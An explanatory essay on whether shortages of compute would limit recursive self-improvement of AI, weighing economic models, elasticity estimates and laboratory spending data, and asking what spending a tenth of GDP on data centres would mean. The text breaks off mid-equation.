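# Compute as a limit on recursive self-improvement, and whether societies will spend a tenth of GDP on data centres

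## What compute does in AI research and what a tenth of GDP means

Recursive self-improvement occurs when AI systems help develop more capable AI systems, which in turn help develop even more capable ones. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an extreme version, in which a machine designs better machines than people can. AI companies already practise a milder version by using their own models to write research code and run experiments. All of this work requires compute, or computing power, which people measure in operations performed, number of chips, or the electrical capacity of the data centres that house the chips.

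Even if AI can do AI research, progress may still have to wait for more chips, and someone would have to pay for them. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, yearly investment in compute may exceed a tenth of world output. AI research may or may not need spending on that scale, depending on what the chips are used for. Whether the spending is affordable depends partly on which output the tenth is measured against.

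### What the chips are for

Training compute produces the final version of a model. Experimental compute tests research ideas, largely through trial training runs. Inference compute runs finished models, some of which now do research.

An AI model's capability depends on both training compute and algorithmic efficiency, usually written A, which is higher when it takes less training compute to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gauges progress in A by the training time required to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The paper mostly assumes that capability depends on A multiplied by training compute, so doubling either one has the same effect. On that assumption, a laboratory that cannot buy chips can try to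 make up for the shortage by improving its algorithms.

Experiments are harder to replace with reasoning. To find out whether a new training recipe works, researchers have to train a model with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took the other 10%. Estimates for Chinese companies show a similar split. A more capable researcher, human or AI, can choose better experiments and waste fewer, but still has to run some.

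Inference compute determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run. Cunningham and colleagues suggest treating this workforce as a quantity set by inference compute, multiplied by a quality adjustment that rises with the model's capability. The quantity seems to be growing very fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it may still be small. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what laboratories spend on inference for research.

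All of these uses draw on much the same pool of chips, so a chip running a coding agent is unavailable for experiments. Agents that can work around the clock will produce many ideas that need testing. Better models can therefore let researchers do more with the same compute while also increasing demand for it.

### When improvement speeds itself up

Economists who study this loop start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it has one equation:

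dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve. R is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress, and if λ is below 1, some of the extra effort duplicates other researchers' work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder further gains become as algorithms improve.

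Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, R^λ / A^β. If β is positive and research effort stays constant, the growth rate falls as A rises. Technologies normally follow this pattern. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has taken more and more research.

The returns to research, r = λ/β, are the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does the research, so that R grows in step with A, replacing R with A makes the growth rate A^(λ−β). Each improvement in the algorithms then raises the rate of the next one if r is above 1 (λ > β) and lowers it if r is below 1.

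Some invented numbers show how sharply the two cases differ. Let λ be 1, and let the first doubling of A take twelve months. With r at 2, the next doubling takes about eight and a half months, the one after that six, then a little over four, and on paper an unlimited number of doublings fits inside three and a half years. With r at one half, the second doubling takes two years and the third takes four. (No real process would follow the first path for ever, because the exponents would change along the way. A few years of it would be quite enough to matter.)

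The historical record does not settle whether r is above or below 1, the dividing line. Cunningham and colleagues take both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs to have roughly tripled each year, which puts r at about 1. But they also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would put r at about 2 if research inputs still tripled.

The assumption that effort grows in step with A is also doing a lot of work. On a fixed stock of chips, better algorithms make the AI researchers more capable, but they do not add a single chip for experiments. If experiments are what hold research up, effort rises by less than A does. Cunningham and colleagues therefore state a more general condition in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. They trace each path by which a rise in A feeds back into dA/dt,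 multiply the elasticities along that path, and add up the paths. In their baseline model there are two:

(direct effect of A on dA/dt) + (effect of A on capability × effect of capability on dA/dt) > 1

The left side is the total elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A. With chips and human researchers held constant, a value above 1 produces self-sustaining acceleration, meaning the growth rate of A keeps rising. At exactly 1, A grows exponentially, and below 1 its growth rate falls over time.

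The simpler condition is a special case of this one. In Jones's equation, the direct effect is 1−β. If a one percent rise in A raises research effort by η percent, the total effect is (1−β) + λη, which exceeds 1 exactly when r × η exceeds 1. If effort rises in proportion to A, η is 1 and the condition reduces to the simpler one, r > 1. If a shortage of experimental compute holds η to one half, r must exceed 2.

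Much of the dispute about compute is therefore about η, and whether it falls as the number of AI researchers grows and the number of chips does not. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, frame this using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The scarcer input limits output if σ is below 1, but not if it is above 1. Whitfill and Wu tie the answer to whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or have to run experiments at the scale of the largest models.

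### Full automation and acceleration are different things

AI research becomes automatable, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, when AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, on its own and at equal cost. Automation in this sense doesn't guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, which concerns how the growth rate changes afterwards. Good thought that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion," but the equations don't support "unquestionably".

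A laboratory that replaced all its researchers with AI systems and became ten times faster overnight would still slow down from there if r × η were one half. The initial jump might deliver years of progress in months, but each doubling would take longer than the one before unless the laboratory added chips. Slow adoption or regulation could also keep people in jobs that machines can do.

The condition can also be met while humans remain involved. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop as a gain in research productivity, some fraction of which survives evaluating, training and deploying a successor and returns after a delay. That fraction can be high even if people still do a substantial part of the work, provided they check and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. The delay deserves as much attention as the gain, because even a strong loop would seem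 slow if each cycle took two years.

There is also a wider feedback loop, in which more capable AI raises output, or just the revenue of the company that sells it, and the proceeds buy more chips for every use. Compute then becomes part of the loop rather than an outside input. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could in principle sustain an acceleration even if better algorithms alone could not. But AI would have to become useful to paying customers, because systems that improved only at AI research would speed up algorithmic progress without bringing in much revenue for data centres.

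### A tenth of what?

GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. "A tenth of GDP" is ambiguous in at least three ways, and the amount of spending it implies can differ several-fold depending on the interpretation.

A tenth of GDP in 2026 would be about $12.6 trillion for the world and $3.3 trillion for the United States. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, projects world output for 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Market rates are the better measure here because chips sell for much the same price everywhere. For the United States, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), reports current-dollar growth at an annual rate of 6.2%. Applying the published quarterly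 growth rates to the mid-2025 level of about $30.5 trillion gives roughly $33 trillion a year, though BEA's annual revisions could change that slightly.

It is easy to confuse a tenth of US GDP with a tenth of world GDP, because commentators often divide American companies' worldwide spending on data centres by US GDP. If those companies spent $3.3 trillion in a year, that would be a tenth of US output but only 2.6% of world output.

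Spending a tenth of GDP every year (a flow) is far more ambitious than accumulating chips and buildings worth a tenth of one year's GDP (a stock). Ignoring wear and GDP growth, five years of spending at 2% of GDP would build up that stock. The total a company announces for a multi-year building programme is closer to a stock, so comparing it with a single year's GDP makes the yearly spending look several times larger than it is.

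The last ambiguity is how much the spending adds to GDP. Capital expenditure, the money companies spend on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, includes imports. GDP counts only domestic production, so BEA subtracts them. If an American company buys $100 of servers and $70 of the value comes from abroad, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $70, and US GDP rises by $30. James Hamilton, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), wrote that AI investment was contributing a lot to American growth, but that its net contribution was more modest because much of the money went on imported goods.

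| Meaning of "a tenth of GDP" | Dollar size |
|---|---|
| US output, spent every year | about $3.3 trillion a year |
| World output at market exchange rates, spent every year | $12.6 trillion a year |
| World output at purchasing power parity, spent every year | $22.3 trillion a year |
| US output, as an accumulated stock | about $3.3 trillion in total, or $0.66 trillion a year for five years |
| World output at market rates, as an accumulated stock | $12.6 trillion in total, or $2.5 trillion a year for five years |
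| US output, as domestic value added | about $3.3 trillion a year of US production, which takes $6.6 trillion of gross spending if half the value comes from abroad |

For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel, so the gap between gross spending and value added mostly closes. The remaining risk is double counting, because the chipmaker's sales and the data-centre owner's capital expenditure are largely the same dollars. The Epoch AI projection compares yearly investment, including chip factories as well as data centres, with world output. A tenth of world output is about $12.6 trillion a year today. The IMF expects world output to reach $158.4 trillion in 2031, when a tenth would be $15.8 trillion.

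### Two questions and four views

Whether compute limits recursive self-improvement and whether societies will fund more compute are independent questions. Some people think AI research needs more compute to speed up, because ideas are worth little until someone tests them at scale. Others think software can improve faster on a fixed stock of chips, as AI researchers learn to get more out of each experiment.

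Some economic models imply that AI will attract investment equal to a tenth of world output, because automating most human work would be so valuable. Sceptics expect the economy to limit the growth of compute well before spending reaches that level, because spending that multiplies every year eventually outgrows what GDP can support. This dispute matters most if better software is not enough to sustain recursive self-improvement, since AI research could then accelerate only as fast as people can finance and build data centres. If better software is enough, a shortage of money would slow recursive self-improvement without stopping it.

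## The case that AI research needs more compute to speed up

Theory rarely tells AI researchers in advance which ideas will work, so the pace of research depends on experiments. If a laboratory gained a million AI researchers overnight, each as good as its best human researcher, but no new chips, within hours they would propose more experiments than the chips could run in a year. They could speed up research a good deal at first by debugging one another's code and debating which experiments to run first. But once the laboratory was running only the most promising experiments, free of bugs, a second million researchers would have very little left to improve, and research would speed up further only with more chips.

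This argument applies even to flawless AI researchers, because they would still have to wait for experimental results. The problem gets worse if results from small experiments don't carry over to large models. A method that helps a model with ten million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) may do nothing for one with a trillion. Researchers would then need trial runs that grow along with the laboratory's best models, so each increase in the size of those models would raise the compute needed for a useful experiment.

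### What unlimited researchers could add

Economists describe this kind of dependence with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Let K be research compute, meaning the chips available for experiments, and let L be cognitive labour, the combined thinking of human and AI researchers. Research effort, the R in Jones's equation, is then

R = [γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

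The weight γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how well one can stand in for the other, and it fixes the elasticity of substitution:

σ = 1/(1−ρ)

A negative ρ puts σ below 1, and a positive ρ puts it above 1.

If the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, R also starts at 1. If ρ is negative and L grows indefinitely while K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, the labour term drops out, and R approaches 2^(−1/ρ). For ρ = −1 that limit is 2, so an infinite number of researchers would only double the laboratory's research effort. For ρ = −0.2 the limit is 32.

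| Cognitive labour, with compute fixed | R if ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) | R if ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83) | R if ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | R if ρ = 0.5 (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

A ceiling of 32 would still allow a very large burst of progress. If λ is 1, 32 times the effort makes research 32 times as fast, at least until new ideas become harder to find. The ceiling also depends heavily on γ, the weight given to compute. If that weight is two-thirds instead of half, the ceilings fall to 1.5 and about 7.6.

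Self-sustaining acceleration is a stricter test because it requires r × η to exceed 1, where r is the returns to research and η is the response of research effort to better algorithms. If the AI workforce grows in step with algorithmic efficiency, η starts at one half in every column of the table and falls as labour grows. Once labour has grown tenfold, η is 0.39 if ρ is −0.2, so r would have to exceed 2.6. If ρ is −1, η is 0.09 and r would have to exceed 11.

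The question is hard to settle from experience because ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 give nearly the same result when labour grows only tenfold, as the top row of the table shows. The results diverge when labour grows a thousandfold or a millionfold, which is far more than any laboratory has tried.

### An estimate from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from what laboratories bought. In their model, if σ is above 1, runaway improvement on fixed chips requires only that r exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1−γ). If σ is below 1, improvement can run away only if each discovery makes the next one easier (β below zero in Jones's equation). They find a negative β fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

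Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations of headcount, wages, compute and the rental price of chips. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over that period. A laboratory that can easily replace people with chips should have responded by shifting its budget towards chips. In the equation they estimate, w is the wage and p is the price of compute:

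ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/p) + constant

The slope is the elasticity of substitution. The estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

They then ran a version in which research needs experiments near the scale of the laboratory's largest models. This version replaces raw compute with the number of such experiments the laboratory can run, x·K/T, where T is training compute. The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs. A laboratory that can trust results from experiments at a thousandth of full scale has an x of 1,000. Better algorithms do not increase the number of experiments, because they raise effective research compute and effective training compute in the same proportion. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, so the estimate is best read as zero. Research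 would then need researchers and experiments in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries.

The same purchases yield different answers because the two prices moved in opposite directions. A unit of compute became cheaper relative to wages, but a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive because models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Over the same period, the share of spending that went on wages declined. When laboratories spend a growing share of their money on something, they are probably using it to replace something else if its price is falling, but they probably can't do without it if its price is rising.

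Twenty-seven observations from four companies would be thin evidence even if every number were right, and many are rough. The headcounts include staff who do no research. Many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu partly guessed which chips each laboratory was using. The figure for research compute is the weakest, because they had only one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. In the frontier-experiments version, this means assuming that the number of experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

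The raw-compute estimate holds up less well in their robustness checks than they suggest. Restricting the data to 2020 onwards lowers its σ from 2.58 to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently gives 0.89, below the line of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. At equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would imply a ceiling of roughly 300 times the starting effort, so the practical difference might be small for a long while. The frontier-experiments estimate stays close to zero or below it in every check.

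One statistical result favours the frontier-experiments version. If raw compute were the right input, controlling for training compute should not change the estimate, but the estimate disappears. Both versions could still be wrong, and the data cover only ordinary human staff, so they don't show what happens when researchers become faster or cleverer. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the findings inconclusive. The conclusion of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) seems about right. The limited data count against a software-only explosion if experiments have to grow with frontier training runs, but nobody knows whether they do.

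Much therefore depends on x, which would rise if AI researchers became steadily better at extrapolating from small runs. The same chips would then support more useful experiments. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, the best-known critic of the bottleneck argument, sees small experiments as one possible way around the bottleneck. There is also some evidence that AI systems get more out of each experiment when they think more. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, tested Anthropic's Opus 5.0 at four levels of thinking. At the most demanding level, the model had to keep working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens (word fragments) or the current experiment had finished. Its compute multiplier, the benchmark's score for how much it got out of its experiments, rose with the amount of thinking. The extra thinking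 uses inference compute, however, which offsets some of the saving.

### A threefold discount

If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but a shortage of chips still slows research. In 2025, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill estimated how large this effect might be. Their central estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models were between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. Those estimates used the number of published papers to measure research input and did not account for compute.

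If the stock of chips is fixed and σ is 1, research effort responds to extra labour only in proportion to labour's share, so r must be multiplied by one minus the share of compute. Ho and Whitfill estimated that share from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which contained about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, making compute 59% of the total. The share rises to about 75% if only research staff are counted and their equity is included. Ho and Whitfill settled on two-thirds, which divides r by three and lowers estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below the threshold.

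They also estimated r from OpenAI's own growth between 2022 and 2025. Compute spending rose about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Weighting compute at two-thirds gives an r just under 1 before the discount and about 0.3 after it. The estimate probably understates the returns somewhat, because OpenAI also drew on research by outsiders, whose numbers grew more slowly. It also assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently. Even so, r would have to be three times larger to cross the threshold, so these errors would have to be large to make up the difference.

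Ho and Whitfill themselves think that more statistics on this sort of data won't help much. They would rather give different researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each group discovers. They would also test whether methods that succeed in small training runs keep working in large ones, and measure how much of past progress came from better data. But testing a method at the frontier takes a frontier laboratory's chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making such trials cheaper by substituting AI labour for human labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Compute is the constraint if doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing but doubling both would achieve a lot.

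One small test shows how easily people could mistake a shortage of ideas for a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe work by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. That money paid for experiments as well as thinking, so more chips were available to anyone willing to pay. The agents seem to have found the easy improvements and then run out of good ideas.

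### Algorithms that need scale

Compute may also limit progress after the experiments are over, if the best algorithms help only in very large training runs. An influential estimate is that algorithmic progress made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of those gains, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the changes they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two each, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

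Much of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017, and it displaced an older design called the LSTM. In Gundlach and colleagues' small training runs, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 training budgets gives an advantage of about 350 times. A further factor of 3.7 came from the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training data. The rule's benefit also grows with scale. Together with smaller improvements, these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of that, measured in logarithms.

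If this is right, much of what looked like steady improvement in ideas came from buying more chips. For a small training run of 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from algorithms at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would have brought in a decade. They also point out that an algorithm with large benefits at scale can look unremarkable in a small trial. A laboratory short of compute might therefore discard its best ideas without knowing it.

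The estimate extrapolates a long way, from models of at most 29 million parameters to 2023 compute budgets of about 10^22 operations. There was little published work on tuning the LSTM for larger runs, so a better-tuned version might narrow the gap. The estimate also covers innovations only up to 2023, which leaves out most of the training by trial and error that produced today's reasoning models.

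In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues take the idea to its extreme. Instead of the usual formula for capability, C = A·T, suppose that

C = min(A, T)·T

where min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. If A and T are both 10, C is 100. Raising A to 1,000 while T stays at 10 would lift C to 10,000 under the usual formula, but here it remains at 100. Doubling T to 20 then raises it to 400. Automated researchers could produce one brilliant algorithm after another, and capability would not move until the laboratory had the training compute to use them.

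Cunningham and colleagues also offer a good reply to their own example. Laboratories expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for algorithms that would make good use of them and had little reason to look for ones that would work very well on a small cluster. Economists call this directed technical change. An AI system trying to improve itself on fixed hardware would have strong reason to look for those small-cluster algorithms, as academic groups with few chips already do to some extent.

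That reply weakens the historical evidence considerably, because the record comes from an industry whose compute kept growing, but it doesn't show that good small-scale algorithms exist. Academics have had reason to look for them for years, and the gains at small scale still seem modest, although academics are few compared with the AI workforce people imagine. The distinction matters a lot for forecasts, and Whitfill, with Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, has examined how slower compute growth would affect AI time horizons, the length of task that models can complete.

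### Where the chips go

Laboratories' spending suggests that they consider experiments worth paying for. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Documents that OpenAI showed investors listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which raises the research cost to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion. It put the cost of the final runs behind released models at about $500 million. The largest of these was probably GPT-4.5, which may have used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for three to five and a half months. The other $4.5 billion includes generating artificial training data and training models that OpenAI never released, so not all of it went to experiments.

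Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research and development compute spending that went to final training runs at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies much smaller than OpenAI. They used documents the companies published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of the total at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

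The figures give only limited support to the idea that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can see what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's hardly does. Even MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its Hailuo video models are left out of the final runs, although Denain and Wu regard that as a lower bound. The figures also measure dollars, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments' share of the actual computing would be somewhat smaller than their share of spending.

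A large share for experiments shows that laboratories value them, but it is weak evidence about σ, because laboratories would also spend heavily on compute if it could easily replace researchers and kept getting cheaper. Rapid growth in their compute is ambiguous for the same reason. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. It puts OpenAI's 2026 commitments for compute of every kind at around $50 billion, roughly three times its total compute budget for 2025, though much of that will serve customers.

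### Laboratories that cannot get enough chips

US export controls have created something closer to an experiment, because Chinese laboratories have talented researchers but far fewer chips than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Chinese models have nevertheless stayed fairly close to American ones, which suggests that chips are not all that matters. DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model of early 2025 may have used only a tenth of the training compute of the OpenAI model it rivalled.

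Part of the explanation is that they didn't have to discover everything for themselves. Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, doubts that laboratories with few chips invent better methods faster than those with many, and most of the important inventions he lists came from OpenAI and Google. Copying published or rumoured methods helps, but the larger laboratories copy too. He thinks the biggest advantage comes from training on the output of an American model, which passes on some of its abilities. He roughly estimates that this could reduce the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The practice also seems widespread. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to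 offset the chip restrictions.

The Chinese record is poor evidence that ingenuity can replace compute, because a company that trains on Claude's answers benefits from experiments that Anthropic ran on its own chips. A frontier laboratory attempting recursive self-improvement with a fixed stock of compute would have no more advanced laboratory to borrow from.

Chinese companies' forecasts of what would happen if they lost more chips may be better evidence. Moonshot, a Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months and relies partly on computing capacity overseas. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects that interval to stretch to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas capacity. It would still have the same researchers,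 so the estimate implies that they could not make up for the missing chips. But a release also needs a final training run, which would take longer on fewer chips, and nobody can estimate σ from the delay without knowing how much of Moonshot's compute is overseas.

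## The case that software can improve faster on a fixed stock of chips

A laboratory that cannot buy more chips can still get more research out of the chips it has. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same data centre can run twice as many, all looking for the next improvement. Better algorithms can also make each AI researcher cleverer and reduce the compute each experiment needs. If every round of improvement arrives faster than the one before, the result is a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better software alone. It would not require anyone to finance or build new data centres.

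The AI workforce could be enormous from the start, because training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimated that the chips needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second. They expected many millions of copies within a few years. The first systems able to do all of AI research might take so much compute to run that ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts, but Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to reduce that compute quickly.

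They guess that such a workforce would cut the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency from about six months to one or two. The pace after that depends on r, the returns to research. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software improves about 30-fold in just under a year. That is roughly similar to the yearly gain they attribute to software and hardware combined. If r is 3 instead, the three doublings after the first take 19, 12 and about 8 days.

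### The evidence on r

Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 1 to 4. Their best evidence comes from computer vision, where Epoch AI compared gains in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers publishing in the field. Its median estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Algorithms in general have improved by about 28% a year while the number of American programmers grew by about 7%, which gives an r of 4. Eth and Davidson advise treating that last estimate especially cautiously.

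The fields closest to modern AI therefore point to an r of about 1.5. Eth and Davidson reach the upper part of their range by adjusting r upward twice, by up to a factor of two each time. One adjustment covers improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it tools. The other covers new abilities, which measures of efficiency miss. Both adjustments go in a sensible direction, but their size is largely a guess.

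A bigger difficulty is that compute was growing quickly in the years these estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to software may have come from the extra chips. Eth and Davidson accept this and lower their range to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware, which spans the threshold. They argue that a software intelligence explosion is plausible, and their case depends on how well AI researchers could manage without more compute for experiments.

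### Davidson's replies to the compute objection

Economists at Epoch AI made the objection using an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If the same value held for AI research, and the CES function weighted compute and labour equally, unlimited AI researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold on a fixed stock of chips. Estimates from elsewhere in the economy imply a maximum speed-up of roughly 2 to 100 times. Davidson answers at length in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

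Davidson starts with the economic estimates, and evidence supports him here. The studies typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two, while a software intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also tend to measure effects over about a year, and longer-run estimates of σ are higher. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms eventually find production methods suited to whatever inputs they have in abundance. In Davidson's judgement, fast AI researchers could make that adjustment in days or weeks. But if the studies are weak evidence about extreme ratios, they can't show whether the ceiling is high or low.

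The same studies cover what happens when firms hire more workers, but not what happens when workers become smarter or think faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best one, and the median answer was six times. This is a reasonable point about what the economic data leave out, but the estimate is based only on the opinions of eight people.

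His most important reply is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given capability. In the CES function, doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the value of σ. So as long as the experiments don't have to grow, effort keeps pace with algorithmic efficiency, the bottleneck disappears, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration goes back to r > 1.

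The two estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* conflict because only one assumes that research requires experiments near the scale of frontier models. Davidson replies that small experiments may be enough. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. This supports Davidson's reply, though predicting how one training recipe will perform at scale is easier than discovering which of a hundred will perform best there. Eth and Davidson also concede that if the frontier model were the size of a hypothetical GPT-12, experiments on a model the size of GPT-3 might reveal little.

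Davidson also points to the past decade, when training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is probably his best argument, but the work by Gundlach and colleagues weakens it. If much of the measured progress came from using the transformer at ever larger scale, growing training runs would have kept the measured rate up even while researchers found new ideas more slowly.

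AI researchers could also choose their experiments better and stop each run as soon as its result was clear. The TasteVal results give this some support, but the size of the savings is a matter of judgement. Davidson adds that laboratories could turn to work that needs few large experiments, such as better tools and instructions for finished models, and that only one such route has to succeed.

His estimate of the maximum speed-up rests on judgement alone, informed by conversations with AI researchers. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than 30-fold. He works backwards from these judgements to infer that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1, and acknowledges that a sceptic could instead accept a lower maximum.

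Davidson argues that, within his range for σ, the exact value matters little until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That seems to understate the effect of σ. With a thousand times the labour and no extra experiments, a σ of 0.83 already cuts research effort to about a third of its level at a σ of 1, and r would have to exceed 5 for progress to keep accelerating. His overall estimate is fairly cautious, though, at a 10–40% chance that better software alone will multiply effective training compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency) by at least 100,000 in under a year.

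### Long training runs

Better algorithms often help only once a laboratory has trained a new model with them, and in early 2025 a frontier training run took about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), also by Davidson, examines whether that delay would stop the acceleration. A laboratory could use some of its efficiency gains to finish training sooner rather than train a better model in the same time. In his median case, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which the laboratory uses to halve the length of its training runs, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

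That result assumes that training runs have already been getting shorter. Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which runs still take 100 days when full automation arrives. In that model, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining (16 months instead of five in the main case), and only extreme assumptions bring it under ten months. With 30-day runs, it takes about twice as long as without retraining. These figures depend on assumed parameters, and the times would be longer if laboratories couldn't split a training run efficiently across many chips. Still, retraining seems to affect the speed of an explosion more than whether it happens.

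### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Thomas Houlden combine these factors in a simulation for Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It begins when a laboratory replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so cognitive labour rises 900-fold. They assume that compute then stays fixed and that people never pause the work for safety checks or legal advice. They also set σ to 1, which rules out a ceiling.

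Full automation first makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. After that, the time each doubling takes changes by a factor of

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

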